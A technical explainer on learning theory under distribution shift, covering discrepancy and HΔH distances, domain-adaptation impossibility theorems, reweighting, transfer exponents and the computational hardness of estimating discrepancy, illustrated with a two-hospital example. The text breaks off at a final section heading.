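# Learning under distribution shift without assumptions on the test distribution

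## Training on one distribution and being tested on another

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data it is later used on. The classical theory of learning assumes that both come from the same distribution. In practice the distributions differ, sometimes with dangerous results. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) cites several studies of medical AI in which models for detecting diseases such as skin cancer and pneumonia generalised badly, often because of distribution shift. The theoretical question is what one can prove about a classifier's mistakes on new data that is unlabelled and comes from an unknown distribution.

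### Two hospitals

Stavropoulos gives an example in *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Hospital A has records of past patients, including the outcome of a treatment. Hospital B has to decide whom to treat, but its records don't include outcomes, so all the evidence about outcomes comes from A.

A record is an input x, a list of d numbers or d yes-or-no answers, where d is the dimension. The label y is +1 if the treatment helps the patient and −1 if it does not. A classifier h is a rule that gives every possible input a label. A's labelled records come from the training distribution. B's patients come from the test distribution, and they also have labels, but the learner never sees them. The marginal of each distribution is the distribution of the inputs alone.

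The training error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a fresh patient from A, and the test error is the same probability for a patient from B. (Practitioners often use "training error" for the share of mistakes on the very records the learner saw. Here it refers to the whole distribution.)

In covariate shift, the marginals differ but the rule that labels the inputs stays the same. B's patients may be older than A's, but a given record would have the same outcome in either place. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained to spot abnormal lung scans using scans made before 2019. It may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes, since its training data contained none. If B gave the drug at a different dose, however, the labelling rule could change, and that would no longer be covariate shift.

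### What learning theory promises without shift

Some regularity has to link inputs to labels, or no amount of data would help. Theorists express it through a concept class, a set of labelling rules with which they compare the learner. Three classes come up again and again:

- A halfspace labels an input by the side of a hyperplane on which it lies. Example: treat if 0.6 × age + 0.8 × blood pressure is at least 130.
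- A conjunction is an AND of yes-or-no conditions. Example: fever and cough and not vaccinated.
- A DNF formula is an OR of conjunctions. Example: (fever and cough) or (rash and not vaccinated).

In the realisable setting, some concept in the class labels all training and test data correctly. In the agnostic setting there may be no such concept, so the benchmark in ordinary agnostic learning is opt, the smallest training error that any concept in the class achieves. Under distribution shift, the joint error λ also matters. It is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single concept in the class achieves.

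Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard model of learning without shift, dates from a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the work that followed. Given a limited number of labelled examples, a PAC learner for a class must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is at most ε, for every distribution and every target concept in the class. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance of an unlucky sample, and "approximately correct" refers to ε. An agnostic learner must reach error at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any classifier in the class.

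Conjunctions show how such a guarantee arises. The learner starts with the conjunction of all d conditions and their d negations. For each patient the treatment helped, it removes the terms that patient doesn't satisfy. The remaining conjunction agrees with every example.

A rule that agrees with a large enough sample is likely to do well on new patients, because a bad rule would probably have disagreed with some of the examples. A rule with error above ε agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. In a class of N rules, the chance that any such bad rule agrees with the whole sample is therefore at most N(1 − ε)^m, which falls below δ once m reaches (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)). There are 3^d conjunctions of d conditions, because each condition can appear, appear negated or be absent. With d = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 2,290 records.

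There are infinitely many halfspaces, so the VC dimension replaces the count N. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the plane, halfspaces can label three points that are not on a single line in all eight ways, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. In d dimensions it is d + 1. Up to constant factors, the VC dimension determines how many labelled examples PAC learning needs.

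### Running time and hardness

Even with enough records, finding a good rule can take too long. By the usual convention, an algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial in d when other parameters, such as ε, are fixed. Even a running time of d^(1/ε²) meets this definition, though with d = 100 it means 10^8 steps at ε = 1/2, 10^32 at ε = 1/4 and 10^200 at ε = 1/10. A fully polynomial algorithm is also polynomial in 1/ε. If it took d³/ε² steps, it would need only 10^8 at d = 100 and ε = 1/10.

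The bad case occurs, for example, in agnostically learning halfspaces without shift when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. For this problem, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) cites matching upper and lower bounds of d^(1/ε²), up to constants in the exponent. The lower bound, like many hardness results for learning with shift, holds in the statistical query model, a restricted model of computation.

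In the statistical query model, the learner asks for averages instead of looking at single records. For example, it can ask what fraction of A's patients are over 60 and recovered, and it receives an answer that is correct to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent and many other common methods work this way. A problem is hard in this model if every such learner needs either a huge number of queries or extremely precise answers.

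*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) gives the usual reason for working in a restricted model, which is that ruling out every polynomial-time algorithm would require proving P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. The alternative is to rely on a conjecture, which may turn out to be false. Hundreds of studies relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which says that some problems can be solved only by trying nearly every possible answer. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* records the first reactions of the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis and of a long-standing sceptic, all of whom are helping to organise an independent review. Lower bounds for statistical queries don't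 depend on an unproven hypothesis.

Statistical query lower bounds are strong evidence that a problem is hard, but not proof, because they cover only algorithms that tolerate imprecise answers. The standard exception is parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. No efficient statistical query algorithm can learn them, but Gaussian elimination learns them quickly from noiseless examples. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe another exception, the recovery of a hidden signal from a noisy four-way array of side p. Efficient statistical query algorithms need at least about p³ samples, while a spectral method, based on eigenvalues, succeeds with about p².

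Other hardness claims rest on the difficulty of learning DNF formulas. After four decades of work, the fastest PAC learner known at the time of Servedio's survey took about 2^(d^(1/3) log s) steps for DNF formulas with s terms, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Theorists therefore take a task to be hard if a fast algorithm for it would also yield a fast learner for DNF formulas. Agnostic learning of conjunctions is such a task, even though conjunctions are about the easiest class to learn in the realisable setting.

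### Why a learner that must always answer can fail

The PAC argument for conjunctions relied on A's examples to eliminate bad rules. But a rule that is bad only for B's patients can agree with all of A's records, however many there are.

Goldwasser and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the training distribution is concentrated on a single point. Suppose the only measurement is age, every patient at A is exactly 60, and the treatment helped them all. One halfspace predicts benefit at 60 and above, and another predicts benefit at 60 and below, so they agree at 60 and disagree at every other age. If B has no patients aged 60, any label a classifier gives a patient there is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The classifier's two possible test errors therefore add up to 1, and the larger is at least 1/2, which is no better than tossing a coin. More records from A would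 not help, nor would unlimited computing time or a complete list of B's ages.

The setting in this example is realisable, and the labelling rule is the same in both hospitals. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves more generally that, even if some classifier does well on both distributions, the covariate shift assumption is not enough for successful learning unless the marginals are also similar.

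Rich training data does not remove the problem, as another example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows. A classifier with a training error of 1% has a test error of 100% if the test distribution consists of copies of a single input that it gets wrong. Spammers who want to get explicit images past a filter have good reason to search for such an input and send it repeatedly. The same thing can happen without an adversary if a new disease fills B's wards with patients whose scans closely resemble one another. Each scan might look normal on its own, so that only the number of similar scans is suspicious.

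Repeating a single input also defeats a classifier that can refuse to answer but must fix in advance which inputs it will refuse. If the classifier accepts any input that it gets wrong, the adversary can repeat that input. To detect the repetition, a learner has to look at the unlabelled test data. Before Goldwasser and colleagues combined refusal with unlabelled test data, no guarantee existed for arbitrary pairs of distributions, even for a class as simple as intervals on a line.

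### Three responses

The oldest response is to assume that the two distributions are close. The resulting bounds add a distance between the marginals, such as the discrepancy, to the training error and λ. They do not cover either example above, because a large shift makes the distance term large. Closeness also does not always limit how much data is needed. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions relate and with a small class that fits the test data perfectly. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often much cheaper to get than labelled ones.

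Another response is to let the learner refuse to predict, either for single patients or for the whole of Hospital B. Refusal must be limited, because a learner could otherwise meet any error guarantee by never answering. If the learner can refuse single patients, it must rarely refuse those like the patients at A. If it accepts or refuses B's records as a whole, it must accept them when the two marginals are equal.

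The remaining response is to make assumptions only about the training distribution, for instance that A's inputs follow a Gaussian, and leave B's inputs unrestricted. These assumptions are meant to make learning faster. They do not remove the impossibility by themselves, so researchers combine them with refusal. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that without some such assumption, even halfspaces are hard for a learner that may reject the whole test set, unless DNF formulas are easy to learn.

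Some theorems assume that B's patients resemble A's in a stated way, and guarantee low test error only under that assumption. If the assumption is false, the guarantee does not apply, and B may have no sign of this. Other algorithms run a check on B's unlabelled records before releasing a classifier. For every test marginal, with high probability, either the check fails and B gets no classifier, or the check passes and the classifier has low test error.

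Deciding whether two high-dimensional distributions are close can take a number of samples exponential in d, as Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan note, so a practical check has to test a weaker property that still controls the error. No check on unlabelled records can detect a change in the labelling rule, because B's records would look the same if every outcome were reversed. When theorists in this field say they assume nothing about the test distribution, they mean they assume nothing about its marginal. Their theorems still relate A's labels to B's, either by assuming that one concept fits both or through the term λ in the error bound.

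## Bounding test error by a distance between the two distributions

If Hospital B's patients are similar enough to Hospital A's, a classifier with low training error should also have low test error. The classical theory bounds the test error by adding a distance between the two marginals to the training error. If the distance is too strict, the bound is useless even for a harmless shift.

### Total variation distance

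The total variation distance between two marginals is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. It ranges from 0, when the marginals are equal, to 1, when they have no inputs in common. If one fixed rule labels the patients of both hospitals, the inputs that a classifier gets wrong form the same set for both, and the probability of that set differs between A and B by at most the total variation distance. The test error is therefore at most the training error plus the total variation distance.

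The total variation bound is correct but often useless. Suppose each input is a single risk score, and A's scores are uniform on the even multiples of 1/1000 (0, 0.002, ..., 0.998) while B's are uniform on the odd multiples (0.001, 0.003, ..., 0.999). The set of even multiples has probability 1 at A and 0 at B, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows a test error of 100%.

A threshold classifier, which predicts +1 when the score is at least t, cannot separate even multiples of 1/1000 from odd ones. Two thresholds s < t disagree exactly on the scores in [s, t). The multiples of 1/1000 in that interval alternate between even and odd, so the two counts differ by at most one. Each score has probability 1/500 in its own hospital, so the rate at which the two thresholds disagree changes by at most 1/500 from A to B, and by exactly 1/500 if only one score lies in the interval.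 The discrepancy is the largest such change, 0.002.

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) also point out that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of total variation for arbitrary distributions. For instance, if the score is continuous, a sample from A and a sample from B will almost never share a value. The total variation distance between the two samples is then 1, even if scores have the same distribution at both hospitals.

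### Distances that depend on the concept class

The remedy is to compare the marginals only on sets relevant to the concept class. For a collection 𝒜 of sets, the d_𝒜 distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two marginals assign to the same set in 𝒜. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) first applied this distance to the problem. For a concept class H, it used the collection 𝒜 that contains, for each classifier in H, the set of points that classifier labels +1. This version is often written d_H.

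A year later, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues corrected the theorem in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. They replaced those sets with the sets on which two classifiers in H disagree. The resulting distance is called the HΔH distance, where Δ stands for the symmetric difference of two sets.

An example shows why the theorem needed this correction. Each patient is a point in the plane, and H is the set of halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. A's patients lie in two small clusters, one to the left of the origin and one to the right. B's lie in two small clusters, one above the origin and one below. Each pair of clusters is spread smoothly and symmetrically about the origin, so every line through the origin has half of A's patients and half of B's on each side, and d_H is 0. Suppose the treatment helps exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 0, but the learner picks the rule x₁ − x₂ >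 0. The two rules agree on all of A's patients and disagree on all of B's, so the learner has training error 0 and test error 1, even though the true rule is in H and has error 0 in both hospitals.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalised the HΔH distance to the discrepancy distance, which works for any loss function. For two predictors of survival time, for example, the loss could be the squared difference between their predictions, and the discrepancy would be the largest change in the average loss from A to B. In classification, the discrepancy is half the HΔH distance because its definition omits the factor of 2. The discrepancy can be 0 for two different distributions, so it isn't a distance in the strict mathematical sense.

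| Distance | Sets it compares | Even and odd scores | Clusters in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | All sets | 1 | 1 |
| d_H | Sets that one classifier labels +1 | 0.004 | 0 |
| HΔH distance | Sets on which two classifiers disagree | 0.004 | 2 |
| Discrepancy | Sets on which two classifiers disagree | 0.002 | 1 |

### Deriving the bound

Let h be the learned classifier, which belongs to the concept class. Let f be the concept in the class whose training and test errors have the smallest sum, λ. The learner doesn't need to know f. The proof has three steps.

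1. If h gets one of B's patients wrong, then either h and f disagree on that patient or f is wrong too. So the test error of h is at most the rate at which h and f disagree at B, plus the test error of f.
2. By the definition of discrepancy, h and f disagree at B at most as often as they do at A, plus the discrepancy.
3. If h and f disagree on one of A's patients, one of them is wrong. So they disagree at A at most as often as the training error of h plus the training error of f.

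Adding these up, the two errors of f combine into λ:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + λ + discrepancy.

Suppose h has a training error of 4%, f has errors of 2% at A and 3% at B, and the discrepancy is 6%. Then h and f disagree on at most 6% of A's patients, and therefore on at most 12% of B's. Adding f's 3% error at B gives h a test error of at most 15%. For the even and odd scores, if one threshold labels everyone correctly and h makes no errors at A, the bound is 0.2%, compared with 100% using total variation.

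The proof only compares h with f, so it doesn't need a maximum over all pairs of concepts. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) uses a localised discrepancy, which fixes one of the two classifiers to h.

The bound also counts unavoidable errors more than once. Suppose there is no shift, the best classifier in the class is wrong 10% of the time, and the learner finds it. The training error is 10% and λ is 20%, so the bound is 30% although the test error is 10%. Mansour and colleagues proved a rival bound that gives 10% here. It is the sum of four terms:

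- the lowest test error in the class
- the rate at which h disagrees at A with the best classifier for A
- the discrepancy
- the rate at which the best classifiers for A and for B disagree at A

Neither bound is always smaller. The rival bound also depends on which classifier is best for B, which the learner can't observe. Stavropoulos removes the training-error term differently, using a training objective called shift multiaccuracy.

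### What the learner can estimate

A's labelled records give an estimate of the training error. The discrepancy involves no labels, so unlabelled records from both hospitals are enough to estimate it. In the version of the bound in *A theory of learning from different domains*, the discrepancy between two samples of m unlabelled records replaces the true discrepancy, at the price of an extra term

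4 √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where v is the VC dimension and δ is the chance that the samples mislead. For halfspaces on ten measurements, v is 11. With a million records from each hospital and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.07. The constants are pessimistic. What matters more is that the formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or on the shape of either distribution, and that the required sample grows roughly in proportion to v.

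Mansour and colleagues replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the sample. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) treats this change as one of the major differences between the two approaches. Rademacher complexity can give a tighter estimate because it depends on the data.

We can estimate d_H by mixing the two hospitals' records, removing the outcomes, and training a classifier from H to tell which hospital each record came from. If the samples are the same size and H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, d_H between the samples is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the lowest error of any classifier in H on this task. The distance is 0 if no classifier in H does better than guessing (e = 1/2), and 2 if one separates the hospitals perfectly (e = 0). Finding the best classifier can take too long, so researchers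 usually use an approximation.

Ben-David and colleagues tried this in their 2006 paper on part-of-speech tagging, which means marking words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained taggers on Wall Street Journal text and tested them on biomedical abstracts, using three sets of features.

| Features | Training loss | Approximate distance (maximum 2) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 million original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
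| 200 random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 features from structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning builds features from how words occur together with words common in both kinds of text. It did best, with a low training loss and a small distance. The random combinations also made the two kinds of text look alike, but lost much of the information needed for tagging. With the original features, the distance was close to the maximum, so the bound allowed any error. The tagger still got three-quarters of the tags right, which shows how loose the bound can be.

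The remaining term, λ, depends on B's outcomes, so it can't be estimated from unlabelled records, however many there are. Blitzer and colleagues left λ out when they compared their theory with experiments, reasoning that for many tasks some classifier does well in both places. This assumption is often sensible, but it can't be confirmed from the data.

A's records can contain information about B even when λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues mention the case where every label at B is the opposite of the label the same input would have at A. A learner that knew this could do well by flipping its predictions, but one that only minimises its training error would do badly.

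### The impossibility theorems

The derivation applies to any classifier in the class, including one chosen without looking at B's records. Ben David and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift combined with only a small discrepancy or only a small λ does not guarantee a low test error, even for a learner that uses the unlabelled test data.

To show that λ has to be small, they used a construction like the one with even and odd scores. Suppose every patient at A has an even score and the label −1. At B, every score is odd, and the labels are either all −1 or all +1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no score has two different labels. The discrepancy is 0.002 in both cases, and the learner receives the same data. As in the earlier example where all of A's patients were aged 60, any classifier the learner outputs is wrong at least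 half the time in one of the two cases. The theorem extends this to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

The value of λ is 0 when B's labels are all −1, because one concept labels everyone correctly. In the other case it is 0.998. A learner that could estimate λ from its data could tell the two cases apart, which is impossible.

The age-60 example, where λ is 0 and the discrepancy is 1, is enough to show that the discrepancy has to be small. Ben-David and colleagues found a less extreme case, in which A does have some patients in B's range. In a version with numbers filled in, the class contains the rules that predict benefit below some score t. A's scores are spread evenly over [0, 1], and the treatment helps all of A's patients except those with scores between 0.97 and 0.99. All of B's patients score above 0.99, where A has only 1% of its patients.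 Above 0.99, the two hospitals' scores alternate like even and odd multiples of a small number, so no score occurs in both.

If B's patients all have the label +1, the rule that predicts benefit for everyone is wrong for 2% of A's patients and none of B's. If they all have the label −1, the rule that predicts benefit below 0.97 is wrong for 1% of A's patients and none of B's. So λ is at most 2% in either case. Covariate shift holds, and the learner can't tell which case it is in. But the discrepancy is 0.99, because the rules with thresholds 0.99 and 1 predict differently for 1% of A's patients and all of B's.

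Ben David and colleagues point out that the result does not depend on the two hospitals sharing no scores. Giving every missing score a tiny probability would not change the outcome, because a learner would need a very large sample before those scores appeared in it. When inputs have many dimensions, two samples rarely contain the same input, so almost any labels are compatible with covariate shift.

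If the discrepancy and λ are both small, the bound guarantees success for a learner that just minimises its training error, and also assuming covariate shift adds nothing. All this concerns worst-case guarantees. Ben-David and colleagues had noted in 2006 that one can construct labels that fit the class at A but not at B. They doubted that such cases arise in realistic problems with a rich enough class, because the labelling rule is usually about as simple at A as at B.

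### Reweighting the training data

When the discrepancy is large, one can try to reduce it by giving more weight to those of A's patients who resemble B's. Mansour and colleagues proposed choosing the weights that minimise the discrepancy between A's weighted records and B's unlabelled ones, and then training on the weighted records. They expected this to help because of a result they proved for support vector machines and similar methods. If both hospitals follow the same labelling rule from the class, the losses of a classifier trained on A's records and one trained on labelled records from B differ at every input by at most a constant times the square root of the discrepancy.

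With a single measurement, the best weights are easy to find. Suppose A has labelled patients aged 40, 50, 60 and 70, and B has patients aged 41, 43, 52, 61, 62, 64, 66, 72, 75 and 78. Each of A's patients gets a weight equal to the share of B's patients between that age and the next age in A, so the weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. These weights minimize the discrepancy for thresholds, but it is still 0.4 because four of B's ten patients are strictly between 60 and 70, where A has no records to reweight. With more measurements, the problem becomes a linear program whose number of constraints can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

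*Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) later gave an algorithm that doesn't use one fixed set of weights. The algorithm had better bounds and did better in the paper's experiments.

Reweighting can also greatly increase test error, as the example with the top slice of scores shows. Without weights, the learner picks the rule with the lowest training error, which predicts benefit only for scores below 0.97 and so for none of B's patients. Minimising the discrepancy moves nearly all the weight to A's patients above 0.99, whom the treatment helped, and the learner then predicts that it helps everyone at B. This cuts the test error from 100% to 0 if B's labels are all +1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are all −1. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it cannot determine whether to reweight.

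The error bound shows what goes wrong in the harmful case:

| | Training error | Discrepancy | λ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| With weights | 0 | about 0 | about 1 | about 1 |

The total hardly changes, but the part that the learner can estimate, training error plus discrepancy, falls from 1 to almost 0, so the method seems to have succeeded. λ rises because the treatment helped the patients in the weighted version of A but does not help the very similar patients at B. Stavropoulos notes that reweighting can increase λ arbitrarily, and that it gives a reliable guarantee only if one has another way to control λ.

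Even when a neural network learns features that make the training and test inputs look alike, a small training error does not ensure a small test error. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple example.

### Density ratios and transfer exponents

Another common assumption is a bounded density ratio, which means that no set of patients is more than C times as likely at B as at A. If the labelling rule is the same at both, the test error is at most C times the training error. With C = 5, for example, a training error of 1% gives a test error of at most 5%. This bound goes to 0 as the training error does, whereas a bound that adds a discrepancy never falls below that discrepancy.

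This bound requires a strong assumption about the test distribution. Hospital B cannot have any kind of patient that hospital A lacks, which rules out a new disease. The assumption also rules out some harmless shifts. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives the example of inputs on two spheres of different sizes around the origin, as might happen if the hospitals used different units. The density ratio is infinite because the spheres don't intersect. But a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin cuts both spheres in the same proportions, so one learned on the first sphere is just as accurate on the second.

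Their own measure, the transfer exponent, compares errors directly. Define the excess error of a classifier as its error minus the lowest error in the class. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C and every classifier in the class,

(excess test error)^ρ ≤ C × excess training error.

An excess training error of 1% means an excess test error of at most 2% if ρ = 1 and C = 2, but it could mean 10% if ρ = 2 and C = 1. A large ρ can arise when A has few patients near the boundary between those whom the treatment helps and those whom it doesn't, so that A's records give little information about exactly where the boundary is. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) expresses the effect in terms of sample size. If the same classifier is best in both places, n labelled training examples are about as useful as n^(1/ρ) labelled test examples. For ρ = 2, 10,000 records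 from A are about as useful as 100 from B.

The transfer exponent can be favourable even when the discrepancy is large. Suppose A's scores are uniform on [0, 2], B's are uniform on [0, 1], and the true threshold is 1/2. The thresholds 0 and 1 disagree on half of A's patients and all of B's, so the discrepancy is 1/2. Yet any threshold's test error is at most twice its training error. The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer, whereas the discrepancy is the same both ways. If A has few patients near the boundary and B has many, moving from A to B is harder than moving from B to A.

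Assuming a small transfer exponent means assuming that every classifier that is nearly the best at A is also nearly the best at B. This assumption restricts B's labels as well as its inputs, so unlabelled records aren't enough to confirm it. Hanneke and Kpotufe also define a version that uses only the marginals. It compares how often a classifier disagrees with the best classifier at A on inputs from A and on inputs from B. This version yields a transfer exponent only under further assumptions, including that the best classifier at A is also the best at B.

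Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, define the weak modulus of transfer. For each ε, it is the largest excess test error of any classifier in the class whose excess training error is at most ε. So if all we know about a classifier in the class is that its excess training error is at most ε, the weak modulus is the best bound we can give on its excess test error. Many of the established distances amount to upper bounds on the weak modulus, which is itself generally unknown and impractical to estimate.

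## Why the distance bounds do not give efficient algorithms

The discrepancy bound is proven, and the number of records needed to estimate the discrepancy is manageable, growing roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. How long the calculation takes is a separate question.

With unlimited computing time, Hospital B would have a safe procedure. It would find the classifier with the fewest mistakes on A's records, compute the discrepancy from the unlabelled records, and reject the classifier if the discrepancy exceeded ε. Because the lowest training error in the class is at most λ, any classifier B accepted would have a test error of at most about 2λ + ε. Klivans and colleagues state this guarantee in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, but add that all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for halfspaces and for decision trees, which classify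 by applying a sequence of simple tests.

### Searching over pairs of classifiers

The discrepancy is a maximum over all pairs of concepts. For thresholds on a single score, an algorithm can find this maximum quickly by sorting the records by score and keeping a running total that starts at 0, adding 1/m for each of A's m records and subtracting 1/m for each of B's. Two thresholds disagree on an interval of scores, so the discrepancy is the highest value of the running total minus the lowest.

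With ten measurements per record, there is no single order to sort the records by. Halfspaces can typically divide 1,000 such records in about 5 × 10^23 ways, giving about 10^47 pairs of divisions. A clever algorithm need not try every pair, but it still has to find the best one.

Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study a simpler problem, in which one of the two halfspaces gives every record the same label. The task is then to find the halfspace whose share of A's records differs most from its share of B's. For n records with d measurements each, exact algorithms take about n^d steps, or 10^30 for 1,000 records with ten measurements. An answer correct to within ε takes about 1/ε^d steps after one pass through the data. At ε = 0.1, that is 10^10 steps for ten measurements and 10^100 for a hundred.

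They also prove that these running times are close to the best possible for algorithms that only test which side of a hyperplane a point lies on. Their construction replaces each of n points with two records a tiny distance apart, one from A and one from B. A pair contributes to the difference between A and B in a halfspace only if the halfspace's boundary passes between the two records. A boundary can generally pass through d of these gaps, but through d + 1 only if d + 1 of the original points lie on one hyperplane. Finding the best halfspace therefore reveals whether such points exist, and any algorithm restricted to these tests needs on the order of n^d of them to determine that.

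For unrestricted algorithms, the same bound rests on a conjecture that this geometric problem has no faster solution.

The construction requires an algorithm to tell d/n from (d + 1)/n, and both are close to 0 when there are many records. Hospital B has the easier task of telling whether the discrepancy is large or small. As Munteanu and colleagues note, a lower bound of 1/ε^d does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is 2^(1/ε) times a polynomial in d. Such an algorithm would be efficient for any fixed ε.

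### Telling a large discrepancy from a small one

Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that even this easier question is NP-hard for halfspaces. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can take two arbitrary finite sets of records and tell a discrepancy of at least 1 − ε from one of at most ε, however small the constant ε.

The proof starts from a problem about noisy labels. Given a set of labelled points, an algorithm has to decide which of two cases holds:

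- some halfspace labels at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points correctly
- no quadratic rule, which labels an input by the sign of a degree-2 polynomial, labels more than 1/2 + ε of them correctly

Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket proved in 2018 that this is NP-hard. It becomes a question about discrepancy if we treat the points labelled +1 as A's records and those labelled −1 as B's, then delete the labels. We can assume the two groups are about the same size, because otherwise a constant rule does better than 1/2 + ε.

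Suppose some halfspace h classifies a 1 − ε fraction of the points correctly. Then h predicts +1, and so disagrees with the constant rule −1, on nearly all of A's records and almost none of B's. The discrepancy is therefore at least 1 − 8ε.

Now suppose no quadratic rule labels more than a 1/2 + ε fraction of the original points correctly. Two halfspaces disagree exactly where the product of their labels is −1, and this product is the sign of a quadratic function because each label is the sign of a linear one. If the two halfspaces disagreed much more often in one hospital than in the other, this quadratic rule or its opposite would exceed that fraction. The discrepancy is therefore at most 8ε. With ε = 0.01, an algorithm that could tell a discrepancy of 0.92 from one of 0.08 would solve the noisy-label problem.

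The proof has to exclude quadratic rules because two halfspaces can separate the hospitals when one can't, as in the earlier example with four clusters in the plane.

The theorem is about worst-case pairs of distributions, so it does not rule out a fast method when A's marginal has a known, simple shape, such as a Gaussian.

### Comparing the distributions directly

One can avoid the search over classifiers by testing whether the two marginals are close, without reference to any concept class. However, Klivans and colleagues note that the number of records this requires can be exponential in the dimension, even in simple cases.

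Suppose a record consists of 100 yes-or-no answers. A's records are uniform over all 2^100 possibilities, and B's are uniform over a randomly chosen half of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/2. But until some record appears twice, both samples look like lists of random answers, and a repeat is unlikely before about 2^50 (roughly 10^15) patients.

This shift would also be harmless for a halfspace. Any two halfspaces that disagree on a sizeable share of all possible records disagree on almost the same share of a random half of them, so the discrepancy is close to 0. Hospital B would need an enormous sample to detect a difference that has almost no effect on the classifier.

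### Collecting more unlabelled test data

Ben-David and Urner used a similar construction to show that unlabelled test data can be of little help under covariate shift. Suppose the treatment helps a randomly chosen half of all possible patients. A's patients are uniform over all possible patients, and B's are uniform either over those the treatment helps or over the rest. The concept class contains only two rules, "treat everyone" and "treat no one".

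The hospitals seem closely related, since no set of patients is more than twice as likely at B as at A, and the discrepancy is 0 because the two rules disagree on every patient in both hospitals. One of the rules is perfect at B, and a single labelled patient from B would show which. But λ is 1/2, because each rule is wrong for half of A's patients.

B's unlabelled records reveal nothing until one of them matches a labelled record from A. If there are N possible inputs, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ when the two samples together contain fewer than

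√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N)

records, provided ε + δ is below 1/2. With 100 yes-or-no answers and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 9 × 10^14 records.

The argument relies on the Left/Right problem, in which an algorithm receives samples from two distributions and a third sample from one of them, and must decide which distribution the third sample came from. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) restates the key lemma that, for any three sample sizes, there is a finite set of inputs large enough that no algorithm can do reliably better than guessing.

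The problem remains even if we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Suppose inputs lie in [0, 1]^d and any two with different labels are at least 1/L apart. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* gives the corresponding lower bound, with (L + 1)^d in place of N. For L = 3 and the same ε and δ, the bound is about 810,000 records at d = 20 and 8.5 × 10^11 at d = 40.

Unlabelled data does help if there is enough of it. Ben-David and Urner analysed an algorithm that discards any of A's records whose inputs never occur among B's and trains on the rest. In the example, all the remaining records have the same label. The number of labelled records needed no longer depends on N, but the guarantee requires at least on the order of N unlabelled records.

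Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, object that this example would be hard even without any shift, because A's labels are random and no learner could predict the outcome of a new kind of patient at A either. If the class is efficiently learnable at A and the density ratio is at most w, training to an error of ε/w at A is enough to keep the error on the test distribution to at most ε. For the conjunctions in the earlier example, w = 5 raises the number of records needed from about 2,290 to about 11,450.

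The objection is fair. The lower bound applies when the learner knows a class that fits B's labels but no small class that fits A's. But the positive result depends on a bounded density ratio. In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) warns that learning the ratio at each point may take unrealistically large samples from B.

### Calling an empirical risk minimiser

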